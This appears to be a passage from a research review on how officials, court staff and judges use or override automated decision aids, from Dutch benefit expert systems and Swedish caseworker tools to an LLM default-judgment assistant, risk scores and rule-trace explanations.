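Case files offer signs of how benefit officials treat a program's advice day to day. Groothuis examined two sets of Dutch files between 1999 and 2002. Earlier researchers had tested expert systems in the laboratory, but to Groothuis's knowledge, nobody had investigated those that government organisations used every day for a complex legal task.

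One set of files came from IHS, the Ministry of Planning's housing-assistance system, and the other from a municipality that used MR-ABW for general assistance. Groothuis and Svensson had already published an overview of the municipal results in *Expert system support and juridical quality* (2000). They asked whether such systems improve decisions and guarantee that clients are treated correctly.

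### A checklist for each decision

Dutch administrative law had no special rules for decisions made with a computer's help, so they had to meet the same standards as other decisions. Groothuis turned the relevant statute and the general rules of administrative law into a checklist, selected decisions at random, and reviewed the file for each one.

The requirements fell into three groups. *Content* concerns the outcome, such as whether the applicant gets a benefit and how much. *Wording* concerns the text of the decision, above all whether it includes the reasons, as the General Administrative Law Act requires. *Procedure* concerns the steps before the decision, such as verifying the applicant's data. Groothuis also recorded whether the program gave full, incomplete or no support for the task in which each error occurred.

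Leaving out the reasons for a decision can remove the last check on the facts. If the office explains in its letter that it thinks Marta shares a household with her colleague, she knows what to dispute. If it only tells her that she doesn't meet the conditions, she may assume that her wages are too high and give up.

### Housing assistance: 200 decisions

IHS handled 75% of applications without human involvement. In the other 25%, an official took part at some stage, for example by entering data the program required. The program generated all the letters, and nobody read them before they went out.

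Groothuis drew 200 of the 1,031,000 decisions on first applications and found 21 errors.

| Support from IHS | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Incomplete | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 16 | 5 | 21 |

Finding no content errors is impressive even for rules that left no room for judgement, because the calculations were complicated. Even so, a sample of 200 without an error is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 15,000 decisions in that year. The study also checked the outcomes only against what was in the files. If an applicant had understated their income and nothing in the file contradicted it, the study would have counted the decision as correct.

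All 16 wording errors came from the standard blocks of text that IHS used to assemble its letters. A few blocks left out steps in the reasoning, so recipients couldn't follow how the ministry had reached its decision. If the sample is typical, about 8% of letters had this defect, or roughly 82,000 in the year. Rewriting those few blocks would have corrected all later letters.

In three of the procedural errors, the program failed to verify data when the law required it. In the other two, an official made a mistake while typing in data from the application form, though neither mistake changed the amount paid.

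### General assistance: 30 decisions

About a fifth of Dutch municipalities used MR-ABW. The municipality that Groothuis studied made 1,145 decisions on first applications in 1999. A random sample of 30 contained 25 errors.

| Support from MR-ABW | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |

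Only eight errors concerned content, and a single decision could contain more than one error, so this doesn't mean that 25 of the 30 applicants received the wrong benefit. Groothuis discussed each error with the manager of the municipality's social security department, who agreed that there had been errors.

The only error in a fully supported task was the missed earnings exemption for a parent of a young child, probably because the official gave the system a wrong answer. "Full support" therefore covers the legal reasoning but not the accuracy of the official's answers. Marta's refusal would belong in the same row of the table.

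Eleven of the 16 errors in incompletely supported tasks were defects in the stated reasons. In each case, the program had supplied a draft that either gave only part of the reasons or left important steps out of a calculation. The officials could have corrected the text in the word processor but didn't.

Wording errors appeared in 12 of the 30 municipal decisions, compared with 16 of the 200 from the ministry, where nobody read the letters. The two programs used different texts, so we can't conclude that the officials made the letters worse. But letting officials edit the drafts did not reliably prevent errors.

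The other five errors in this group were the sanction decisions under article 14(2), in which officials had not considered the claimant's circumstances. These count as content errors, although properly weighing the circumstances might have led to the same sanction in some cases.

### Why officials might skip a step

Groothuis's warning about over-reliance suggests an explanation for the sanction decisions. Officials may get used to thinking that their work is finished when the program's questions stop. The program then produces a draft sanction in proper legal language, with no blank space for the claimant's circumstances. Nothing reminds the official that article 14(2) requires another step, so the official may print the letter without taking it. Officials could also miss incomplete reasons, because a well-written paragraph looks complete.

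This is plausible, and de Bruin and colleagues later listed five interaction causes for this sort of problem. But the files can't establish that it happened. Groothuis had no comparison group of officials who worked without the program. If such officials had made 40 errors in 30 similar decisions, MR-ABW would have been a great improvement, but if they had made ten, it would have made decisions much worse.

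The difference between one error with full support and 16 with partial support is also hard to interpret, because these are totals rather than error rates. Groothuis's table doesn't show how many tasks of each kind the 30 decisions involved. If there were 80 partly supported tasks and 80 unsupported ones, officials would have made errors in 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, which would suggest that partial support is worse than none. If there were 160 partly supported tasks and 40 unsupported ones, the rates would be 10% and 20%, and partial support would look useful.

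The tasks probably differed in difficulty too. Developers find it easiest to automate rules that need no judgement, so the steps they leave to officials tend to be the hard ones. Officials might have neglected article 14(2) just as often with a paper form.

The files also seldom show what an official was thinking. An official who had never heard of article 14(2) would leave the same file as one who assumed the program had dealt with it, or one who considered the circumstances but wrote nothing down. The manager's agreement confirms that there were errors, but not what caused them.

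Finally, the second sample contained only 30 decisions from a single municipality, which may have had unusually poor training or a heavy caseload. Even if those decisions represented that office well, the 12 wording errors would be compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 58%.

An office could test the explanation by withholding the draft text in a random half of its sanction cases. If officials considered the circumstances more often when they had to write their own letters, the draft would be part of the problem. If they neglected the circumstances just as often, ignorance of the law or lack of time would be a more likely cause.

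The study is still useful despite these limits, because testing only the calculations in MR-ABW would have missed almost everything Groothuis found. However, its municipal files are more than 25 years old, and the division of work between officials and programs has since changed. Leeuwarden's Algorithm Register entry for a social-assistance program lists the automatic completion of many requests as an advantage, but officials' freedom to override a program offers little protection in cases they do not review.

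### Earlier and more favourable tests

Groothuis's results contrast with those of several earlier studies. Boyd, Clark and Hanson (1980), in *A Worker-Centered Information System*, randomly assigned 25 student social workers to three experimental groups and a control group. The students assessed 25 client profiles and decided how many hours of service each client should get. Written assessment guidelines alone did not make the awards more equitable. A microcomputer information system achieved the programme's objectives when students used it before deciding, and it did not lead them to conform blindly to group norms, inflate awards or make biased assessments.

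This is some evidence that people don't simply do what a computer suggests. But with about six students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate tendency to conform. The students also had to come up with a number of hours themselves, while an official with a finished draft only has to print it.

The favourable studies of Tessec, the 1980s system for Dutch social assistance, are closer to Groothuis's subject, and they are consistent with the municipal files. A program can halve the number of errors and still leave many, and a file study would find only those that remain. Officials in a trial may also pay more attention to each case than officials who have used a program daily for years.

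Svensson (2002) was puzzled that municipalities rejected Tessec but, about a decade later, widely adopted MR-ABW and its sister programs, which were very similar and performed the same tasks. Svensson attributes this to a change in attitudes to the role of legislation during the 1990s. In *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making* (2002), Svensson also cites the professional status of the officials and closer scrutiny of benefit offices. If this is right, the wide adoption of the later programs is weak evidence of their accuracy, since municipalities had rejected a similar system despite favourable results.

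In the same work, Svensson warned against too much optimism and accepted that objections from legal scholars and social scientists clearly had some validity. But these doubts were limited, and Svensson still expected expert systems to become an important technology for delivering public services.

Some offices built their own systems. Van Noortwijk, Piepers and van der Wees (1991), in *Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, describe a social assistance program that two employees of a Dutch social service began in the late 1980s. They used JURICAS, a tool for building legal advice systems that the three researchers' group at Erasmus University Rotterdam had developed and sold. The employees wanted to automate routine cases, which in many offices made up as much as 90% of the work, to leave more time for the rest. The program would ask questions to identify unusual cases and pass them to an official.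 This approach is sensible, but it catches only the kinds of unusual cases that the builders foresaw. If a claimant's sister has moved in for six weeks after an operation, the case will look routine unless the builders included a question about temporary guests.

Van Noortwijk and colleagues also mention that people who build such programs for their own office don't think the program has to follow every legal rule exactly, because the office doesn't either. An official who checks the advice against the office's usual practice will therefore find no mistake, even if both depart from the statute.

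By August 1990 the program was ready for testing. Future users handled cases both in the usual way and with the program. The researchers could have counted how often the two answers differed and asked an expert which was right, but they report only positive reactions from users and the benefits they expect, without any error figures. They write that the decision-maker will receive a printed report and, after checking it, "only has to sign it". They had an interest in the program's success and did not measure how thorough that check would be.

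### Automated proposals in Swedish social assistance

Swedish municipalities have more recently introduced "robot process automation", software that carries out administrative steps by following fixed instructions. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* explains that the software takes over part of the investigation and proposes a decision, which social workers may then review.

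Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024) report in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* that around 10% of municipalities used software to automate social assistance in their daily work. They collected 800 cases from four medium-sized municipalities, half from before the software was introduced and half from after. The software relieved social workers of some administrative work, but a person still had to make individual assessments.

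Decisions were far less generous after the software's introduction, especially for applications that went beyond the national benefit standard (the fixed amounts for ordinary living costs). Such applications were much more likely to fail. Yet the analysis found no significant relationship between the use of the software and the outcome of an application. Both findings can be true, because the municipalities may have tightened their policies in the meantime, or the later applicants may have asked for different things.

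Those are also the applications that tend to need the most judgement, as the sanction decisions in Groothuis's sample did. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that social workers neglect whatever the software doesn't handle. Nor can fewer awards show whether decisions became more or less accurate, since municipalities could have stopped paying people who weren't entitled or begun refusing people who were. Groothuis checked each decision against the law but had nothing to compare the results with. Stranz and colleagues had a comparison but measured outcomes, not legal errors. A convincing study of a benefit office would need both a comparison and a legal check of each decision.

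### Swedish caseworkers and a statistical recommendation

The most detailed recent evidence on overrides comes from the Swedish Public Employment Service. Its caseworkers decide whether an unemployed person should look for work independently or join a support programme, such as job-search coaching or vocational training. A statistical tool gives them a recommendation. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analysed 130,705 of these decisions, made by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022.

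Unlike MR-ABW, the tool predicts whether a person will find work within six months. It uses 26 pieces of information, including age, education, employment-service history and the unemployment rate in the person's postcode area. It recommends a programme for people who score below a cut-off, and the caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score. The caseworker has no rule trace to compare with a statute, and even a correctly calculated forecast may turn out to be wrong. Marta's official could have confirmed that she was a lodger by reading her tenancy agreement, but a caseworker can't use a jobseeker's file to confirm that they will have a job in six months.

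According to the employment service, the tool classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The service updated the tool in April 2023 because it performed poorly.

Caseworkers overrode the recommendation in 13.5% of cases on average. They departed from 9.3% of recommendations to search independently, but from 53.7% of recommendations to join a programme. The second figure partly reflects how Rambjer identified overrides. The data did not include the actual assignment, so in many cases Rambjer counted a person who hadn't started a programme within three months as searching independently. Someone who found a job before their course began could therefore appear as an override.

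To judge these choices, Rambjer had to estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the tool. This is difficult because nobody can observe how a person on a programme would have fared without it. But the booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers sent hardly anyone to a programme. Rambjer used the outcomes of these caseworkers' jobseekers to estimate how many jobseekers would have found work without a programme.

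The caseworkers did worse than the tool at choosing whom to leave to search for work independently. Among the people they chose, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people. Only 20% of caseworkers outperformed the tool, although 71% did better than random selection.

Overrides were also associated with lower employment overall. Rambjer compared caseworkers who often overrode the tool with those who seldom did. Moving from no overrides to the average rate reduced full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months, the estimated effect was smaller and could have been due to chance, partly because fewer than half of the cases had data for that long. Earnings were about 3% lower over both periods.

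Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance. The table compares the employment rate of people they instead left to search on their own with the estimated rate for all jobseekers without a programme.

| Reason for the override | People | Difference in employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
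| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already receiving help from an organisation funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| On the board of a company, so not eligible | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

Caseworkers made many of these overrides because they knew a fact that the tool didn't take into account, such as a signed employment contract or a seat on a company board, not because they disagreed with the forecast. This is a good use of human review, and a benefit official could do the same with a tenancy agreement. When caseworkers made their own forecasts, they had some success, since the people they considered employable found work more often than average. Caseworkers also gave way to people who declined a programme. These people did badly, but they might have done just as badly on the programme, so the table doesn't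 show that giving way was a poor decision.

Rambjer therefore doubts that poor forecasting explains the whole result. The service aimed both to help those at greatest risk of long-term unemployment and to increase employment as much as possible, and these aims can conflict. A caseworker might give a training place to someone with better job prospects because they would benefit more from it. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers may have been trying to do this but were bad at predicting who would benefit.

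Some caseworkers may also have cared about fairness. The tool recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a much larger gap than the difference in their job prospects justified. After the caseworkers' decisions, the shares were 15.3% and 12.7%. Caseworkers narrowed the gap mainly by sending more natives to programmes. Overrides were associated with lower employment among natives but made no clear difference for immigrants. Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on the importance given to equal access, which the accuracy formula leaves out.

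These results show that staff can regularly override a system for understandable reasons and still make outcomes worse on average. They don't measure automation bias, because they don't show how often caseworkers followed recommendations that were wrong on the information available at the time. The figures also don't apply directly to rule-based systems, because an official correcting a misapplied rule doesn't have to predict an outcome better than the system does.

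*Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment with hundreds of social workers in child protection. It found that working with an algorithm improved both efficiency and equity. Access to the algorithm did not widen disparities between children in health or in surveillance by the authorities, and may have narrowed them.

The child-protection experiment tested the effect of giving social workers a tool, while Rambjer asked whether caseworkers who already had one improved on its recommendations, so both results could hold in the same office. For example, if officials were right in 70% of cases alone and 80% with a program, but would be right in 85% if they accepted all its advice, the program would be worth having even though their overrides did more harm than good.

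## Judges and court staff using decision aids

Unlike most benefit officials, probation officers in the United States federal courts could choose whether to use their program, and they seldom did.

### ASSYST and the problem of disuse

In the late 1980s the US Sentencing Commission introduced guidelines for converting the details of a federal crime into a range of months in prison. A probation officer works out an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from 1 to 6, finds the range in a table, and reports it to the judge. The arithmetic can be laborious. In a drug case, the officer may have to convert gallons of codeine syrup and ounces of fentanyl into an equivalent weight of marijuana, and redo the calculation if new evidence changes one of the amounts.

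The Commission's program ASSYST (Applied Sentencing System) did these calculations. Its developers, Eric Simon, Gerry Gaes and William Rhodes, described it in Federal Probation (1991). The officer entered the statutes the offender had broken, and the program displayed the matching guidelines, prompted for facts such as the value of stolen property, and calculated the range. Function keys brought up definitions, examples and court decisions, and the officer could override the program's choices. Most probation offices had no computer when the guidelines came out, so the developers built every step around menus and tried to make the program impossible to crash. Every federal probation office received a copy in June 1988. The developers called ASSYST a success and wrote that officers had reported saving a lot of time.

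The U.S. Sentencing Commission later surveyed probation officers informally at training sessions and found that they did not use the program often. In *Guideline Training and Education*, a chapter of its 1996 annual report, the Commission announced version 2.1 of the program, with pull-down menus and network access, and said it would probably be the last version because of limited resources.

Officers still needed help. According to the same chapter, the Commission's telephone hotline for judges and probation officers answered 1,341 questions that year. The most common subjects across its hotlines were criminal history and drugs, both of which ASSYST covered. Callers may have asked about them anyway because they needed help with interpretation more than with sums. The hotline staff wouldn't make subjective judgements for callers, but they would talk through different ways of applying a guideline.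 The developers had warned that users needed to know the guidelines whether or not they used the program.

ASSYST had many of the features that usability specialists recommend, so its disuse suggests that acceptance is a separate design problem. A program has to do work that its users want to hand over, in a way that suits how they already work. Leith gives two similar examples. Doctors left Mycin, a program for choosing antibiotics, unused on hospital wards, and one of its creators concluded that experts ignore a tool that doesn't directly help them work as they wish. CASE, a sentencing program for magistrates, never got beyond demonstrations. Its designer expected it to free magistrates from remembering the rules, but Leith argues that technical law was not the difficult part of their job. Leith's explanation is plausible for ASSYST too, though an informal survey can't confirm it.

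### The Los Angeles default judgment study

Companies that buy unpaid consumer debts sue the debtors, and only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. When a defendant does not respond, the company requests a default judgment, which is a ruling in its favour without a contest. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County passes up to 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff. Its research attorneys have to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and they spend an average of four minutes on each.

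Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a request for default judgment. In 4% of them, a defect such as a late filing of the claim should have prevented judgment. Another 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 32% contained errors that the company requesting judgment should have had to correct first. Automation bias can't explain these mistakes, because the court had no AI assistant when it made them.

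The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to design the Default Assistant, a program that checks seven requirements. It converts the case file, which averages 55 pages, into text and retrieves the pages most relevant to each requirement. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables, and the program confirms that they appear in the file. The model then marks the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation with links to the evidence.

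The Default Assistant is therefore a hybrid. Lawyers wrote out the requirements and broke them into parts, and a case fails a requirement if it fails any part, much as in a rule base. But a language model, not a user, decides whether the file satisfies each part.

To test it, the researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training that a research attorney from the court had helped design. They randomly assigned the students to review cases with or without the assistant. Both groups had the same files, the same checklist and ten minutes per case. The table compares 204 case reviews in each condition, and its defect counts are calculated from the published rates.

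| Requirement | Accuracy, students alone | Accuracy, assistant alone | Accuracy, students with assistant | Defects caught, alone | Defects caught, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and within four years | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance proven | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's last known address proven | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
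| Ownership of the debt proven | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Debtor's agreement documented | 95% | 96% | 98% | no defects | no defects |
| Sworn declaration included | 97% | 98% | 99% | no defects | no defects |
| Request no larger than the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. Students with the assistant were 26% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. Across all seven requirements, that shortens the review from nearly six minutes to a little over four, still slightly longer than the court's attorneys spend on a case.

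The assisted students missed 14 of the 89 defects, compared with 22 for the unaided students. Most of this improvement came from one requirement, and Worledge and colleagues warn that some of the differences amount to one or two cases. The assistant reduced false alarms more than it reduced missed defects. On the five requirements with real defects, unaided students rejected a sound case about 130 times, and assisted students about 70 times.

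Unlike the students, who were too strict, the court tends to approve requests it should reject. In a sample of 92 requests it rejected none, although six had defects that should have ruled out judgment. A tool that mainly stops students from rejecting good claims may not help staff much, since they approve nearly everything. But it could also help staff more than students, because staff have more defects left to catch.

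The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but some followed wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The gains from following correct recommendations were larger than these losses. The design may have favoured the assistant, because the website marked any requirement a student hadn't reached within ten minutes as satisfied, so slower, unaided students could miss a defect by running out of time. The students were also new to the task and used the assistant only briefly. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court, which should show whether experienced staff become more or less careful as they get used to the assistant.

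### Risk scores in front of judges

Most research on judges and decision aids concerns risk scores, which estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research, nearly all of it from the United States. They describe the score as f(X), a prediction from recorded characteristics X, such as age and previous convictions. The judge's own prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant facts missing from the data and ε is distractions such as fatigue. A judge can therefore improve on the score by using U, or do worse because of ε. The final decision may also depend on aims that neither prediction covers, such as punishment.

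The scores are only moderately accurate. One review of six instruments used before trial found that when a defendant who went on to reoffend was randomly paired with one who didn't, the first had the higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and find no sign that judges use them as shortcuts. Their best evidence is the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, in which judges had the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score, for only some decisions. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but they wrongly predicted reoffending, and wrongly ruled it out, at rates not significantly different from those in the comparison group.

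The error rates are more informative than the 70% agreement rate. A separate analysis found that the Public Safety Assessment wrongly predicted reoffending more often than unaided judges did. If judges had deferred to it, their error rate should have risen, but it did not rise significantly. That is good evidence against strong over-reliance on this score, though a few judges could still have followed bad recommendations without much effect on the average.

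In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began to use a risk score at sentencing to identify nonviolent offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off, who received a recommendation for an alternative to prison, with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, so a difference in their sentences should reflect the recommendation. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

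The score influenced judges, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative to incarceration. They were also lenient with young offenders, who tend to have high scores because age is an important predictor. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and that full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so many of these overrides probably reflect a different aim rather than a mistaken prediction.

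Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see this as a reason to worry less about automation bias, while Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find the scores useful. Both may be right, but a judge who has stopped looking at a score is not checking it. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

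Judges who frequently override a decision aid may still override it badly. In Virginia, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

### The bail experiment

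An earlier experiment with laypeople also found that risk predictions had little influence. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, showed 103 Americans short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The participants, most of whom had served on a jury, predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, then saw a program's prediction and answered again. They also read on screen that the program was right for 68% of defendants.

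Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. But they had already agreed with the program 72% of the time. When they disagreed, they switched to its prediction in 340 of 1,458 cases, or 23%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Since every change either corrected a mistake or introduced one, this gain implies about 230 corrections and about 160 new mistakes.

The researchers then tried to make the advice more influential, using new groups of 20 people. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended made no difference, and neither did paying them for correct predictions. Paying them to agree with the program did increase its influence. In one version, participants earned 10 pence for agreeing, whether or not the program was right. They earned 20 pence for correctly disagreeing and lost 50 pence for wrongly disagreeing. They changed their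 predictions about twice as often as the original group, and their final accuracy was 64.5%.

These participants' decisions did not affect anyone's liberty, and giving their own answer first may have made them less willing to change it. The results are more useful for showing what influences people's decisions than for estimating how often judges follow a score.

### From risk scores to rule-based advice

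Suppose Marta appeals against the refusal of her allowance. If a program showed the judge that 60% of claimants in her position share a household, the judge would know that many do not and look for facts about Marta herself. But a rule-based system would return "shares a household, so not entitled", with no indication of uncertainty.

Judges also have more room to disagree with a risk score than with advice that applies a legal rule. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still impose a light sentence, because sentencing has other aims. But a judge who accepts that Marta shares a household has to refuse the allowance, and can depart from the advice only by finding a mistake in the facts or the rule. The many overrides of risk scores therefore don't show that judges would find such mistakes.

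Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review includes one study that comes closer to rule-based advice. In 2012 Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined cases in which people had miscalculated the sentence under sentencing guidelines. The review lists their results as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. A miscalculated guideline sentence is wrong rule-based advice, even though a person produced it. This suggests that a wrong answer that appears to come from the law may still influence judges who resist a risk score. ASSYST could have prevented this sort of miscalculation if officers had used it.

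### Why judges may differ from benefit officials

Professional independence is the most obvious explanation for judges' resistance, but it probably explains less than the weakness of the predictions does. Some evidence does point to independence. Leith doubts that magistrates, who trust their own insight, would want instructions from a program, and Virginia's judges clearly kept to their own views on young offenders. But the lay participants in the bail experiment also mostly kept their own answers, though they had no judicial independence to defend. Judges don't resist all outside advice, either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

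The volume of cases seems more important. A judge at a sentencing hearing usually has the defendant in the room and lawyers on both sides to point out mistakes. The Los Angeles attorneys have four minutes, a file of about 55 pages and usually no defendant. Their position is much closer to a benefit official's, and the audit shows that they miss defects even without a program to rely on. Findings about judges at hearings shouldn't reassure anyone about court staff who process files.

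Whether people follow a decision aid also depends heavily on who has to justify a departure. Virginia's judges faced no meaningful penalty for ignoring the score. The U.S. Sentencing Commission has since introduced a tool that gives judges data on past sentences. Criminal Legal News' *U.S. Sentencing Commission Creates New Sentencing Tool for Judges* reports that the Commission says the data are not a recommendation, so a judge has nothing to depart from. An official who overrides a program may have to explain the decision to a supervisor, while one who accepts its answer probably won't. The payments in the bail experiment created a similar imbalance and were the only incentive that made participants follow the advice more.

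Judges respond to such pressures too. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who wouldn't have. A low score can protect them by serving as a second opinion. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, which fits the idea that the recommendations reduced the consequences of mistakes for the judge. This large effect qualifies the review's conclusion that judges are hard to influence. They seem more willing to follow advice that protects them from blame.

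A judge who receives a risk score still has to make and explain the decision, whereas the Dutch program Groothuis studied gave officials a finished letter. Nobody has tested how much this difference matters for judges. The Default Assistant currently marks requirements and cites evidence, so a reviewer still has to decide whether each requirement is met. If the court later had it draft the judgment as well, staff could approve a case without deciding on any of the requirements.

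## Explanations: whether they help users find errors

The law students in the Los Angeles study could open the case-file passage behind each recommendation. Rule-based systems usually offer a rule trace instead. Designers hope that users who see the reasoning will notice when it is wrong, but experiments support this only under fairly narrow conditions.

### Five kinds of explanation

| User's question | What the screen might show in Marta's case | How the program produces it |
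|---|---|---|
| Why are you asking this? | "A claimant who shares a household does not meet Rule 1" | It displays the rule it is working on and the open condition |
| How did you reach this result? | The rule trace | It works back from the result through the rules it applied |
| Where is that in the law? | A link to the section behind Rule 1 | Developers attached a source to each rule |
| How did similar cases end? | A ruling about another lodger | It compares the facts with those of stored cases |
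| What would change the result? | "Entitled, if she did not share a household" | It looks for the smallest change in the answers that changes the result |

During Peter's consultation in the 1980s, typing "why" showed how the question related to the goal. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for choosing what to ask. Its system checks whether law-enforcement agencies may process or share personal data under European rules. If the facts entered so far don't fully satisfy any rule, the program turns each applicable rule into a tree of conditions and follows it to find the conditions that fail. It then ranks the rules by how far it got through each tree and asks the user about the unmet conditions. When it reaches a result, it displays the legal sources of the rules that led to it.

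Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, set out how a program can build a rule trace. It starts with the conclusion and finds the rule that produced it, then does the same for each fact the rule relied on. It stops when it reaches facts that somebody entered directly. For Marta's claim, the trace might look like this:

- Result: not entitled to the single person's allowance
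  - Rule 1: the claimant must be at least 21, have a low income, and not share a household with another adult
    - At least 21: condition holds
      - Date of birth: 12 March 1992 (source: official's answer)
    - Low income: condition holds
      - Rule 2: wages and other income must come to less than €1,300 a month
      - Wages: €900 (source: official's answer)
      - Other income: €0 (source: official's answer)
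    - No shared household: condition fails
      - Shares a household: yes (source: official's answer)

A long trace is tiring to read, so Seneviratne and colleagues also generate a short version that covers only the last step. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is 0.4, because the limit is about 0.35. The plain-language version gives the 0.4 ratio as the reason but leaves out the limit, so a reader can't check whether the rule is right.

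Several systems connect the trace to the law. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a program for British nationality requirements that can link each determination to the legislation it rests on. *FÆRDXEL* (Cruz-Filipe and Vistrup, 2024) presents an expert system that covers all of Danish traffic law. Its users click through the trace one step at a time and can press a button to see the paragraph or court case a rule is based on.

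Explanations that compare a case with earlier ones suit lawyers, who already argue from precedent. According to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), the simplest kind presents a past case with similar facts and the same outcome. A program can also present a similar case that ended differently, but it may pick a poor one and confuse the user. The loan system has a related problem. When it compares the refused applicant with a successful one, it lists their credit scores of 680 and 700 as a difference, although the credit score did not affect the refusal.

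*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a set of facts as explaining an outcome if all of them are true, the outcome would be different if all of them were false, and no smaller set meets both conditions. For Marta, the set contains only the shared household. If she also earned €1,500 a month, the set would include her income too, because changing either fact alone would still leave her without the allowance.

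This sort of explanation would point Marta's official to the answer that decided her claim, but it is less clear whether it would prompt the official to check that answer again. Ziadeh and Knoche, who use "counterfactual" broadly to mean evidence against a recommendation, found that studies of such explanations disagree. In some, users spent more time considering the recommendation, while in another, the extra information seemed only to add to their mental workload.

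### Checking or persuasion

The argument that explanations help users find errors depends on five premises:

1. The explanation shows what the advice is based on.
2. If the advice is wrong, the explanation makes the mistake visible.
3. The user knows enough to recognise the mistake.
4. The user reads the explanation carefully enough to find it.
5. Having found it, the user corrects it.

A rule trace does well on the first premise because it records the actual derivation, but it meets the second only for some mistakes. If the rule base contained an income limit of €1,200 instead of €1,300, the trace would print the wrong figure, and an official who knew the limit or opened the link to the statute could spot it. But if a fact is wrong, the trace repeats it as if it were established, showing "Shares a household: yes" in the same way as the date of birth.

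FÆRDXEL has the same limitation. A user who clicks on a fact from the case finds no further explanation, because somebody typed that fact in. Cruz-Filipe and Vistrup tried the system on a real court case, and it reached the same conclusions as the judge about which laws the defendant had broken. But they noticed that most of the discussion at the trial was about which facts had enough evidence, and FÆRDXEL can't help with that. Users can still remove a disputed fact and see whether the result changes, which helps them see which facts are worth arguing about.

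A trace can also leave out relevant evidence. Neither rule refers to rent or food, so the trace doesn't include the facts that would cast doubt on Marta's refusal.

The rival argument is that explanations persuade people because they look rigorous. A trace has numbered rules, references to the statute and no gaps in its logic, and a reader may infer from its sound reasoning that the facts are right too. This is consistent with Dijkstra's study, in which participants found problems easier when they saw production rules and believed an expert system had written them. If this argument is correct, people will be more likely to follow wrong advice when it comes with a trace.

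Both arguments could be true of different readers, but they predict different experimental results. If explanations mainly help users check the advice, users should follow less of the wrong advice. If explanations mainly persuade, users should follow more of the advice, whether right or wrong.

### The cost of verifying an answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a way to predict which effect will be stronger. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. This saves effort only if verifying the answer takes less work than solving the problem afresh. Their main example is a maze. Finding a way out takes a long search, but if the system draws its route on the maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.
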